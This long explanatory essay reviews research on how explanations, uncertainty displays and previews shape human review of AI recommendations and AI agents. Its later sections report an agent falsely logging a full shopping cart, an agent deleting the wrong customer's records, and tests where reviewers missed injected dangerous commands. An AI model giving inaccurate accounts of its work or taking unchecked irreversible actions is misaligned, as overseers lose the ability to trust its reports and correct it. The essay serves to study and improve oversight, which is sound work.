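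The AI in the story was also unrealistic, because any one of the nine factors would have been enough to change its prediction, and a real model would rarely give something like an office plant so much influence. But Tešić and Hahn expect counterfactuals to have at least as much effect in unfamiliar fields, where people have weaker beliefs. By that reasoning, a loan officer should be harder to mislead about lending than a layperson, but the experiments didn't include professionals or ask participants to approve decisions.

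People's stated confidence was a poor indicator of their beliefs about causes and their willingness to recommend actions. In the first experiment, people who saw counterfactuals were less confident in their expectations than those who heard nothing about AI, but more willing to recommend the actions. The difference in confidence did not recur in the second experiment. A bank that only asked reviewers how sure they felt could miss a change in their beliefs about causes.

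### What a warning can correct

In the second experiment, the warning groups read that AI systems learn correlations, and that a factor correlated with higher pay doesn't necessarily cause it. Those who saw counterfactuals also read that the explanations described these correlations. Everyone in these groups saw the warning on its own page and again before the questions.

Among people who saw counterfactuals, the warning significantly lowered recommendations (*p* = 0.01), to about the level of people who saw only the AI's prediction. But people who saw both counterfactuals and the warning still recommended the actions significantly more than people who had heard nothing about AI. The warning made no significant difference to people who saw only the prediction. Knowing that an AI uses a factor may be enough to make people think the factor matters, even when they are warned about correlation.

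The warning also seems to have lowered recommendations for almost all the factors, whether or not they were plausible causes. But some correlations do reflect causes, and a loan officer who doubts everything equally may reject a payment plan that works along with an automatic transfer that doesn't. It would be more useful to mark the actions whose effects the bank has tested, or estimated under the conditions that a sound causal forecast requires.

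Accurate instructions about causes don't always work. *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients* describes an experiment on causal illusions, in which people come to believe that an ineffective drug works. Telling participants how patients had ended up in the treated and untreated groups did not weaken the illusion. The experiment did not involve AI, and its instructions differed from Tešić and Hahn's, but it is a reason not to assume that every correct explanation of cause and correlation will help.

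### Explaining an outcome makes it seem likelier

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people who explain a possible event come to think it more probable. In *Social Explanation and Social Expectation*, Ross, Lepper and colleagues (1977) had students read the case histories of real patients and explain why a patient might later have done something, such as killing himself or running for office. The students then rated that event as more likely, even when they knew the researchers had made it up.

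Imagining an event can make people more confident that it will happen. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked people before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. They tended to predict that the candidate they had imagined winning would win. Koehler (1991) reviewed such experiments in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* and concluded that when people treat a possibility as true for a while, they start to interpret the evidence as if it were true and become more confident in it.

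A reviewer who reads "expected loss: $900" might imagine the applicant missing payments, remember two earlier late payments, and find the refusal more convincing than the figure alone would justify. This could be one reason people who saw predicted profits or losses in the loan pilot accepted more of the AI's recommendations, though the pilot didn't test this. Showing results for every option may be safer, because the reviewer has to imagine more than one future.

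Detail could make reviewers' predictions less accurate. *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* reports that when people predicted details of a sports game before predicting the winner, they gave less weight to the information that best predicted who would win, presumably because less useful facts had become easier to remember. Their predictions got worse for only some kinds of game. If the effect carried over to lending, a vivid account of how a borrower might fall behind could distract a reviewer from the borrower's actual risk of default.

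Giving a probability may not make a forecast sound more tentative either. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that a prognosis becomes more credible when a doctor backs it with a percentage or a statistical model. This is an argument about medical language, not an experimental finding, but it fits the results of *Oncotype DX results increase concordance in adjuvant chemotherapy recommendations*, a study of a genomic test for early breast cancer. Oncologists were absolutely certain of their treatment recommendation in 17% of cases before they saw the patient's recurrence score and in 58% afterwards, while uncertain cases fell from 39% to 6%. Some of the extra certainty may have been justified, since the score gave them new information. Testing that would require comparing the oncologists' certainty with how often their recommendations were best for the patient.

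*AI Transparency Paradox*, a working paper by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, examines the review of automated advice more directly. In the study, 257 medical students in China each divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses in each of 15 cases, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and could then revise their numbers. Some students also saw the medical reasons for the advice.

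The researchers measured confidence by squaring a student's five probabilities and adding the squares, which gives 0.2 for an even split and 1 for complete certainty. Reasons made students more confident whether the AI was right or wrong. When it was wrong, average confidence was 0.840 without reasons and 0.886 with them. When it was right, the averages were 0.890 and 0.922.

The increase is easier to interpret as a single probability. If a student had one favourite and split the remaining probability evenly among the other four diagnoses, 0.840 would mean being about 92% sure of the favourite, and 0.886 would mean about 94%. Students who received wrong advice gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 14% without explanations and 9% with them, so most of the false confidence was present without explanations. Khanna and colleagues claim that explanations raised confidence most among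 students who had been least certain, but their table shows larger increases among the more certain half when the AI was wrong.

### A well-known average and an unpredictable case

Suppose a bank has enough money to lend to only one of two applicants. Its model predicts an average profit of $800 on a loan to the first and $500 on a loan to the second. Profits on individual loans vary around those averages with a standard deviation of $2,000. The bank has made 10,000 similar loans of each kind.

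The standard error measures how precisely the bank knows an average. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of cases, which here is $2,000 / 100, or $20. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, while the range that would contain 95% of individual loans extends 1.96 standard deviations.

| | First loan | Second loan |
| --- | --- | --- |
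| Predicted average profit | $800 | $500 |
| 95% interval for the average | $761 to $839 | $461 to $539 |
| Range for 95% of individual loans | −$3,120 to $4,720 | −$3,420 to $4,420 |

The first loan has a 54% chance of earning more than the second, but it looks certain to do better if the screen shows only the intervals for the averages. The 54% is the chance that the first loan's profit minus the second's is above zero. This assumes that the two profits are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), so the difference also follows one, with an average of $300 and a standard deviation of √(2,000² + 2,000²), or about $2,828.

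The bank should still choose the first loan, other things being equal. The average is a good guide to a policy, even when it is little help in judging a single applicant, because small advantages add up. If the bank faces 100 such choices and always takes the better loan, it has an 86% chance of ending up ahead of a bank that always takes the worse one. After 1,000 choices, the chance is above 99.9%.

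Overconfidence does harm when a reviewer has other information. Suppose the officer learns that the first applicant is about to lose an important customer, which lowers the expected profit on that loan by $500. The first loan had a $300 advantage, so the second is now better by $200. But the first loan would do better 90% of the time only if its original advantage were about $3,600. An officer who felt 90% sure after seeing the screen would be acting as if the advantage were 12 times its real size, and might dismiss the news.

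The 54% depends on the two results being independent, which is reasonable for two unrelated applicants. It is less reasonable for two actions towards the same person, such as giving a borrower a payment plan or not. If she is likely to do well or badly either way, the results are correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, the better action would lead to the better result 63% of the time. The bank can't measure this correlation directly, because it never sees both results for one borrower.

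### Confusing the two kinds of uncertainty

*How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) tested whether people mistake a precise average for a predictable result. Online participants imagined a contest in which whoever slid a boulder farthest across the ice won 250 "Ice Dollars". They could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 for the standard one. Individual slides had a standard deviation of 15.3 metres, so the special boulder would beat the standard one 57% of the time.

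Some people saw a chart with 95% intervals for the two averages, while others saw intervals for individual slides. Everyone then said how much they would pay for the special boulder and how often they expected to win with it.

People who saw intervals for the averages thought they would win 86% of the time, while those who saw intervals for individual slides thought they would win 67% of the time. On average, the first group would pay 80 Ice Dollars for the rental and the second would pay 50, but it was worth only 17.5, the prize multiplied by the seven-point increase in the chance of winning. Showing how widely individual results vary therefore reduced the error, but people still overestimated the advantage.

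These results come from the 1,743 people who correctly answered that two equal boulders would each win half the time. About a quarter of participants failed this check, but including them gave similar results. The participants were laypeople, and their task involved no AI and no decision for them to review.

Training doesn't seem to prevent the mistake. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports three randomised experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Participants significantly overestimated the effects of treatments when they saw only how precisely researchers had estimated an average. These participants, too, were reading scientific findings, not reviewing a system's recommendations. But a hospital or bank would expect doctors and data scientists to read forecasts correctly, so it seems unwise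 to assume that a loan officer would do better.

### Showing how widely results scatter

The obvious remedy is to show the range of individual results. In a second experiment, with 1,830 people left after the same check, Hofman and colleagues compared that display with two others. One kept the intervals for the averages but drew them on an axis long enough to fit individual slides. The other was an animation in which each frame showed one random slide of each boulder. Participants also placed 100 balls along a scale to show where they thought 100 slides would land, and the researchers used these placements to calculate how much scatter people expected.

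| Display, with the 4-metre advantage | Average price people would pay | Standard deviation people expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intervals for the averages | 88 | about 11 m |
| The same intervals on a longer axis | 70 | about 11 m |
| Intervals for individual slides | 52 | about 17.5 m |
| Animation of individual slides | 49 | about 17.5 m |
| Correct answer | 17.5 | 15.3 m |

The displays of individual slides also helped people tell a small advantage from a large one. For other participants, the special boulder was 16 metres better on average and would win 76% of the time, 19 points more often than with the small advantage. Their estimates of winning were only 3 points higher than with the small advantage when they saw intervals for the averages, but 10 points higher when they saw individual results. This matters for review because an officer needs to know which recommendations are close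 calls.

Captions can also reduce overconfidence. In the first boulder experiment, some captions described both the precision of the average and the scatter of individual slides. With these captions, the gap between what the two groups would pay fell from 30 Ice Dollars to 18. The gap in their estimates of the chance of winning also narrowed, but people who saw intervals for the averages still overestimated more.

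Showing only the range of individual results isn't enough when the average is poorly known. Suppose the bank has made so few loans like the first one that the standard error of its predicted profit is $1,000 instead of $20. The standard deviation for a new loan is then √(2,000² + 1,000²), or about $2,236. The range on the screen widens only from $3,920 to about $4,380 on either side of the average. A reviewer would hardly notice the difference, although the bank can no longer be confident that the first loan is better, even on average.

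The reviewer should respond differently to unavoidable randomness than to gaps in the model's knowledge. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* makes this point about clinical systems, most of which combine the two into one confidence score. Doctors have to accept the randomness and manage the risk, but they can respond to a gap in knowledge by collecting more data or asking an expert. A loan officer could likewise request more documents when the bank has seen few similar applicants. Zhang, Heck and colleagues found that people judged results more accurately when they saw both kinds of uncertainty than when they saw only the precision of the average, so showing both on a screen need not confuse people.

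Reviewers may still struggle with such displays. In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, pharmacists used a system that identified pills and plotted its uncertainty. Those unfamiliar with statistical charts found the plot hard to understand. One pharmacist was sceptical at first but said that trust grew quickly after more examples, perhaps only because the chart had become familiar. A bank could check whether its officers understand the scatter by asking them to assign a probability to each range of possible profits, a method Hu and Simmons (2023) describe.

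### Counting cases and watching possible futures

A simpler option is to replace percentages with counts, such as "30 of 100 borrowers like her default". Hofman and colleagues cite research from several fields in which counts improved people's judgments. One common display is a quantile dotplot, which shows the possible results as, say, 20 equally likely dots, so the reviewer can count how many fall below zero. Hofman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which these plots helped people make better decisions about public transport.

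Chart designers often add a mark for the average, which could draw attention away from the scatter. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, tested this with intervals, density curves, dotplots and animations, each with and without the average. Adding the average slightly biased people's estimates and decisions. Leaving it out may help a little, though a bank's reviewers need the expected profit to compare options.

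Animations of possible results also rely on people's ability to count. In the boulder experiment, they worked about as well as static ranges, although an earlier study had found that animations worked better. Hofman and colleagues suspect that their first question, about two equal boulders, kept people in every group from thinking that the special boulder was worse.

An animation also takes time to watch. Theirs showed 2.5 frames a second, so a reviewer with 15 seconds per case would see about 37 frames. With the two loans above, there is roughly a 30% chance that the worse loan would look better in most of those frames. The reviewer would then conclude that it was the better loan, even though the display was accurate. A static dotplot avoids this, because the designer can make the dots match the true proportions.

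Counting wins can mislead even when the count is exact. The earlier loan would make $1,500 in seven of every ten possible futures and lose $6,500 in the other three, so lending usually does better than refusing but loses $900 on average. An officer who sees seven good results and three bad ones might approve the loan unless the display also makes the size of each result obvious. The boulder game did not have this problem because the prize was the same however far the winning boulder slid.

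The experiment with medical students gives some evidence on how showing probabilities affects the review of AI advice. Half the students saw a single diagnosis, and the other half saw probabilities for several diagnoses.

| Average probability that students gave the correct diagnosis | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single diagnosis, no reasons | 89.0% | 10.4% |
| Single diagnosis with reasons | 95.6% | 7.3% |
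| Probabilities, no reasons | 85.7% | 18.2% |
| Probabilities with reasons | 91.7% | 11.6% |

Khanna and colleagues emphasise that when the AI was wrong, adding reasons did more harm alongside probabilities than alongside a single diagnosis, lowering students' performance by 6.6 points compared with 3.1. But students who saw probabilities with reasons still did slightly better on those cases than students who saw a single diagnosis without reasons. When the AI was right, students who saw probabilities with reasons did worse than the groups who saw a single diagnosis with reasons. Probabilities seem to have made the advice less persuasive in general, which limits the damage from errors but also leads students to ignore some good advice.

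### Explaining the opposite outcome

If explaining one outcome makes it seem more likely, explaining another might reduce that effect. Hirt and Markman (1995) tested this in *Multiple Explanation* and found that people became less biased towards an outcome after they also explained an alternative. The alternative had to be plausible but didn't have to be the direct opposite. They suggest that explaining an alternative prompts people to consider other possibilities.

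A bank could adapt this by asking the officer, before confirming a refusal, to write one sentence on how the applicant might repay. In our example, the officer might remember the applicant's new job. Before an approval, the officer would explain how the loan could go wrong. A far-fetched answer would not do much good, such as saying that a borrower with secure work and a loan at a profitable rate might win the lottery and repay early.

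Nobody seems to have tested this exact procedure on people reviewing loan decisions. The nearest evidence is from Srinivasan and Thomason's counter-explanations, which participants only had to read. Officers who write their own might think harder, or they might copy the same sentence into every file. Since the counter-explanations helped less when they appeared every time, it would probably be better for a bank to ask only about close or costly decisions.

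### Leaving out the explanation

Khanna and colleagues propose giving reasons only when the AI is confident enough, which they estimate would produce 25 to 40% more value than always giving them. They calculated this figure without testing the policy directly, since every student in the experiment saw reasons either for all the advice or for none of it.

Their results allow a rough check. According to their main table, reasons raised the probability that students gave the correct diagnosis by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, reasons help on average when

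6.3 × *a* > 4.9 × (1 − *a*)

which is true when *a* is above 44%. The paper's abstract gives the two effects as 4.3 and 4.6 points, which would put the threshold at 52%. So a hospital should leave out the reasons only for advice that is about as likely to be wrong as right.

A system choosing among five possible diagnoses could be wrong more often than right. This would be rare for a system that answers yes or no and always picks the answer it rates as more likely, because it should be right at least half the time if its confidence is accurate. If its confidence is inaccurate, it will give reasons supporting some of its worst mistakes.

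The threshold may be higher for skilled reviewers. Among the quarter of students who were most accurate before seeing any advice, reasons added 4.2 points when the AI was right and subtracted 10 when it was wrong. For them, reasons would help only if the AI was right more than about 70% of the time. Leaving out explanations might therefore make more sense for experienced staff than for beginners.

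These averages include both easy and hard cases, and explanations might have a different effect when the AI is unsure. Reviewers would also soon notice that a missing explanation means low confidence. They might then check files without one more carefully, but they might also relax whenever an explanation appears, including when the system is confident and wrong.

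## Does previewing consequences help people oversee AI agents?

A loan officer makes one decision about one applicant, but someone who supervises an AI agent approves a series of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next.

Suppose a bank asks an agent to tidy its customer database. The agent searches for duplicate records, deletes the extra copies, closes the linked accounts and writes to the account holders. A reviewer has to approve each step. Every request looks sensible, but the agent has mistaken a father and son with the same name and address for one person. By the time it asks for permission to send the letters, it has already closed the son's account. The reviewer should have stopped the deletion, but at that point she saw only a command to remove duplicates.

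Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe agents as producing streams of small actions that may each have low stakes but can together have severe consequences. Their example is a research leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Approving every reply would take up most of the time the agent saves her, but if she only looked for patterns afterwards, she might notice a harm too late to prevent it. They suggest that she set rules in advance, including when the agent must ask her, and revise them after seeing what it did. She would then have fewer actions to approve, but she would still have to work out what each of them would lead to.

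The mistakes a reviewer can catch also depend on what she is approving. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a general plan can't catch a mistake in the details of one command. If the agent asks only after doing something irreversible, the request notifies her but gives her no control.

### Simulated futures

*From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) proposes showing users several possible futures before they commit to an action. An agent can explore many sequences of actions while it plans, but the user normally sees only the one it proposes and has to imagine the consequences. The screen would instead show alternative paths, each with its main risks, costs and uncertainties.

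In their example, an agent is planning a trip to several cities and wants to book a flight with a one-hour connection. A user who sees only that the flight is available and cheaper than the alternatives might approve it. A simulation would show that the short connection carries a 30% risk of delay, and that a later flight with a longer layover avoids this risk for $50 more. It would also show a flight to a different airport, which the user might not have considered.

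The user still needs to know what a delay would cost. If every delay meant a missed connection and a $400 bill for a hotel and a new ticket, delays on the cheaper flight would cost $120 on average, and the extra $50 would be worth paying. The two flights break even at about $167 per delay. If a delay only meant arriving an hour late, many travellers would choose the cheaper flight.

He and Lim say a designer has to make three choices, the first of which is how far ahead to simulate. A simulation that stops at the delay leaves out the hotel bill, but one that continues for another ten steps is less reliable and gives the user more to read.

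The designer also has to decide how many futures to show. Three options at each of five steps make 243 possible paths, and most would be nearly identical or irrelevant. He and Lim want the display to pick out paths that involve real trade-offs or hidden risks. That selection can influence the user. In the intensive care study described earlier, doctors were more likely to consider diuretics when the screen mentioned them.

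The remaining choice is how much detail to simulate. Running a piece of code shows a lot about what it does but takes time. A language model can roughly predict the result quickly, but the prediction may include something false or omit an important detail.

He and Lim's article is a perspective paper without an experiment. The 30% and $50 figures are illustrations, and no published experiment seems to have tested whether such previews help people stop an agent's bad actions. The case for previews therefore rests on how accurate they can be and on studies of how people use related displays.

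### What a preview is based on

Before the bank's agent deletes anything, the reviewer could see a written plan, a dry run or a language model's forecast. All three might look equally authoritative on her screen, but they are based on different evidence.

| Preview | What the reviewer might see | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan in words | "Remove duplicate records and keep one copy for each customer." | The agent's description of what it intends to do |
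| Dry run | A list of the 412 records that the command would delete, including the son's | The bank's actual database |
| Forecast by a language model | "Each customer will have one record, and no active accounts will be affected." | The model's training and the information it received about the database |

In a dry run, the software works out what a command would do without making the changes. In a file comparison, it makes the changes on a copy and marks every line that differs from the original.

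Only the dry run would reveal the mistake about the father and son, because the plan is correct and the agent fails to follow it. The reviewer might still miss the mistake among 412 records, but the software could put records with different birth dates at the top.

A dry run can go out of date. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that software often changes while an agent is working, so even a short delay between checking and acting can cause an error. If a colleague adds customers after the dry run, the command might delete records that weren't on the reviewer's list. The bank can avoid this by having the agent delete exactly the records she approved, without searching again.

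A more serious limitation is that many actions can't be tested in a dry run. The bank can't compute how a customer will react to a letter, or what another company's website will show after the agent clicks "buy", but it can at least use a language model to guess.

### Language models as simulators

A world model is a system that predicts the results of actions. The version in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) is a language model that reads the history of a task and the agent's next action, then writes what the agent would see afterwards. It covers seven kinds of environment, including websites, Android phones and command-line terminals. In one example, the model has to predict from the sizes of a program's arrays that the program will run out of memory.

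Language models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) cautions that a model can predict plausible sequences without having learned what actions do. For example, "No active accounts will be affected" could plausibly follow a request to remove duplicates, whether or not it is true.

The model may also lack the information it needs. According to *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026), the full state of a realistic environment may be too large to fit in a prompt, so developers give the model only part of it, and that part can omit the facts that decide the result. If it leaves out birth dates, even an excellent model can't tell the father from the son.

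The accuracy of these forecasts is hard to summarize in one figure because researchers count different things as correct. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) measures the share of 512 new cases on each benchmark in which the model's prediction earns the reward used to train it. A model could learn to earn this reward without becoming equally good at forecasting, so the researchers also had people check the predictions without knowing which model had made each one.

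*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) uses a matching test. The model predicts the page that an action will lead to, and a second language model, the judge, uses that prediction to choose between the real result and the result of a different action. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so a model could score 90% by making a useful prediction in 80% of cases and leaving the judge to guess in the rest.

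Matching is a reasonable test for an agent that has to choose between two actions, because a forecast that the next page will be a checkout page is enough to tell "buy" from "go back". A reviewer needs more detail. For example, she may need to know that the total includes travel insurance that nobody requested.

Some results are also inherently uncertain. In the customer-service tasks in *Reinforcement World Model Learning*, the model's reasoning covers several plausible customer replies before it predicts one. A reviewer shown only that reply would not see how much the outcome could vary, which people tend to underestimate anyway.

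### How forecast errors accumulate

Small errors matter more when a preview covers many steps. If a model forecasts each step correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all *n* steps right is *pⁿ*. At 95% accuracy per step, the chance of getting ten steps right is about 60% (0.95¹⁰).

| Accuracy per step | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
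| 90% | 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since some tasks are harder to forecast than others. If the model were 100% accurate per step on half of all tasks and 90% accurate on the other half, it would still average 95%, but it would get all ten steps right about 67% of the time. Knowing which kind of task she was looking at would help the reviewer much more than knowing the average.

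A preview can still be useful when one step is wrong. For example, a model might get the wording of a confirmation page wrong but correctly predict that the agent will pay the bill. But it could also get nine routine steps right and miss the one that closes a customer's account.

Dry runs can slow the growth of errors. If the software can compute seven of the ten steps exactly and the model has to forecast only three, the chance that the whole forecast is right rises from 60% to about 86%. The software can also make a new forecast after each real step, based on the actual result, so that earlier mistakes don't carry forward. But this can't undo a deletion that the reviewer has already approved.

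### Plans that seem reasonable

A written plan is the easiest of the three kinds of preview for an agent to produce. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested such plans with 248 people on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying by credit card. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulated environment. The study examined the effects of involving people in the planning, the execution or both.

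People's involvement could improve the results, because they repaired imperfect plans and fixed mistakes during execution. But it did not help them match their trust to whether the agent had produced the right outcome. He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. Taking part also required a lot of mental effort, made people less confident in their decisions, and in some tasks made the plan worse.

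Reading an agent's plan can still prevent a lot of trouble, because people can correct a bad plan early. But a good plan is weak evidence that the agent will carry it out properly, and people seem to treat it as stronger evidence than it is.

Experienced users also rely on an agent's plan when reviewing its work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025, most of whom used coding agents daily. The developers put considerable effort into planning with the agent, partly to reduce how much they had to check later. When they reviewed the finished work, many assumed the agent had followed the plan, so they checked the plan instead of the code. One developer said, "I don't care what it does in between."

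The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was because the tasks were small and the agent finished them quickly. Afterwards, the developers often skimmed the changes or relied on software tests. When an agent used a programming library they didn't know, some simply trusted the agent.

These are sensible ways to save time, but each can miss something. For example, in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a set of altered programs that still passed all their existing tests. In one illustration, a program that had counted only exact matches as correct was changed to accept answers with a similar meaning. The program would still run, but its scores would no longer mean the same thing.

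Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and all were fairly experienced with agents. The interviews show what these developers say they do, but not how many mistakes they miss.

### Finding errors in an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people oversee Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The displays described what the agent had already done, so the studies tested reviews of completed actions, not previews.

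In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could edit its plan, take over the browser or approve actions. When the task was to add a pizza to an online cart, only one of nine completed attempts was wrong. But 10 of 12 were wrong when the agent had to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of these cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the correct answer.

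The one failed pizza order shows the danger of relying on an agent's own account. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order, and the agent logged that all three items were in the cart. The participant believed the log, but the browser showed only two items.

The second study compared three ways of summarising an agent's finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a written summary linked its claims to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the requirements of the task and the assumptions the agent had made. People identified 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the written summary and 65% with the specification. They accepted 92%, 83% and 100% of right answers, respectively, so the specification didn't simply make them more suspicious.

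The comparison is rough, because each display had different tasks and only one right and two wrong answers. People also spent the most time with the specification, almost nine minutes per task. Still, the flowchart's poor result fits the evidence on plans. Participants who missed an error often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recruited new participants and combined the specification with the agent's full record in one interface. Each person judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the paper's averages.

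| | Ordinary display | New display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers identified (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers accepted (of 24) | 22 | 24 |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because people stopped rejecting right answers. They accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, an over-reliance rate of 46%.

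The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary display, people were less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so a manager could have asked for a second opinion on the uncertain cases. With the new display, they were about equally confident in both. People missed only 11 errors with each display, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

One possible reason is that the new display put a green check mark next to each requirement listed as met in the agent's record. The researchers added these marks by hand but followed the record even when it was wrong, so a reviewer could see a check mark beside a requirement the agent had failed to meet. A preview that marks an action as safe could mislead people in the same way.

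### How often people approve requests

A preview can help only if the reviewer reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests to take an action. The company takes this as a sign that many users approve without looking.

Like any agreement rate, this figure proves little by itself. It would be more useful to know how often people approve dangerous requests.

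Anthropic tested whether people would reject dangerous commands by giving 1,053 paid testers a coding task. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

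These are the company's own figures, published to support replacing most human approvals with the automated check. The testers worked in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than with their own files. The announcement doesn't give the share of safe commands that the testers or the automated check rejected in this experiment, so we can't calculate how well either distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, and they still missed most of the dangerous commands.

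The company also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Auto mode may not have caused the difference, because users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

Users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. This may mean that people think harder about a few important decisions than about dozens of small ones. But some users probably rejected plans because they had changed their minds about what they wanted, so the 39% figure doesn't show that users are good at finding mistakes.

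Adding a preview to every request would give people more to read when many have already stopped reading. It could also produce too many false warnings. Suppose two of every 1,000 actions are harmful, and a preview correctly warns about 95% of harmful actions but also wrongly warns about 5% of harmless ones. The reviewer would get about 50 false warnings for every two real ones, and might reasonably start to ignore the warnings.

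Previews would probably work better if the agent asked for approval less often. The bank could let its agent search for duplicates freely and require approval only before it deletes records, closes accounts or writes to customers. The reviewer would then see three previews and have time to examine each.

### Where the preview comes from

An agent's forecast of its own action isn't independent evidence that the action is right. If the agent treats the father and son as the same person, its forecast will probably contain the same mistake, and the reviewer may take the agreement between the action and the forecast as confirmation. The loan pilot had a similar problem, because the predicted profits always supported the recommendation. Simulations by language models can be too optimistic or omit important dependencies, as He and Lim acknowledge.

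Manipulative websites make this worse. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 16 types of deceptive web design. One agent, asked to subscribe to a content creator, wrongly concluded that it also had to consent to personalised advertising. If it had previewed its action, it might have described the consent as necessary for subscribing.

Human supervision helped the agents avoid more of these tricks, but not all of them. Tang and colleagues found that supervising an agent narrowed people's attention and added to their mental load. A preview that showed only the agent's next click might narrow their attention further.

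The best reply to this objection is that the preview doesn't have to come from the agent. A dry run takes its information from the real system, so the son's record appears on the list whatever the agent believes. Similarly, in auto mode, the automated reviewer receives the current status of the files before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved changes to a program. A human reviewer could receive the same information.

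A separate model can make forecasts when no dry run is possible. In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026), one model controls the browser and a second predicts the page that the first model's next action will lead to. The instructions tell the second model to forecast bad results truthfully so that the first can reconsider. But the second model also reads the first's summaries and plans, so it could repeat any false assumption in them. Developers in the interviews sometimes gave two agents the same task and felt safer when they agreed. This check has the same weakness if both agents rely on the same misleading page.

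Software can also check the agent's account against a record of what it did. Sun and colleagues developed a method that groups an agent's related messages, commands and results and links them to the original evidence. The grouping uses no language model, so it can't invent facts, but a language model then reads the groups and decides what to tell the user. With this method, eight language models were generally better at finding decisions that users should check and the evidence for those decisions.

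That method works on software projects and on actions the agent has already taken, so it can't stop the first mistake, but it could stop later ones. Before allowing the agent to close any accounts, the software could compare the records the agent deleted with the list the reviewer approved.
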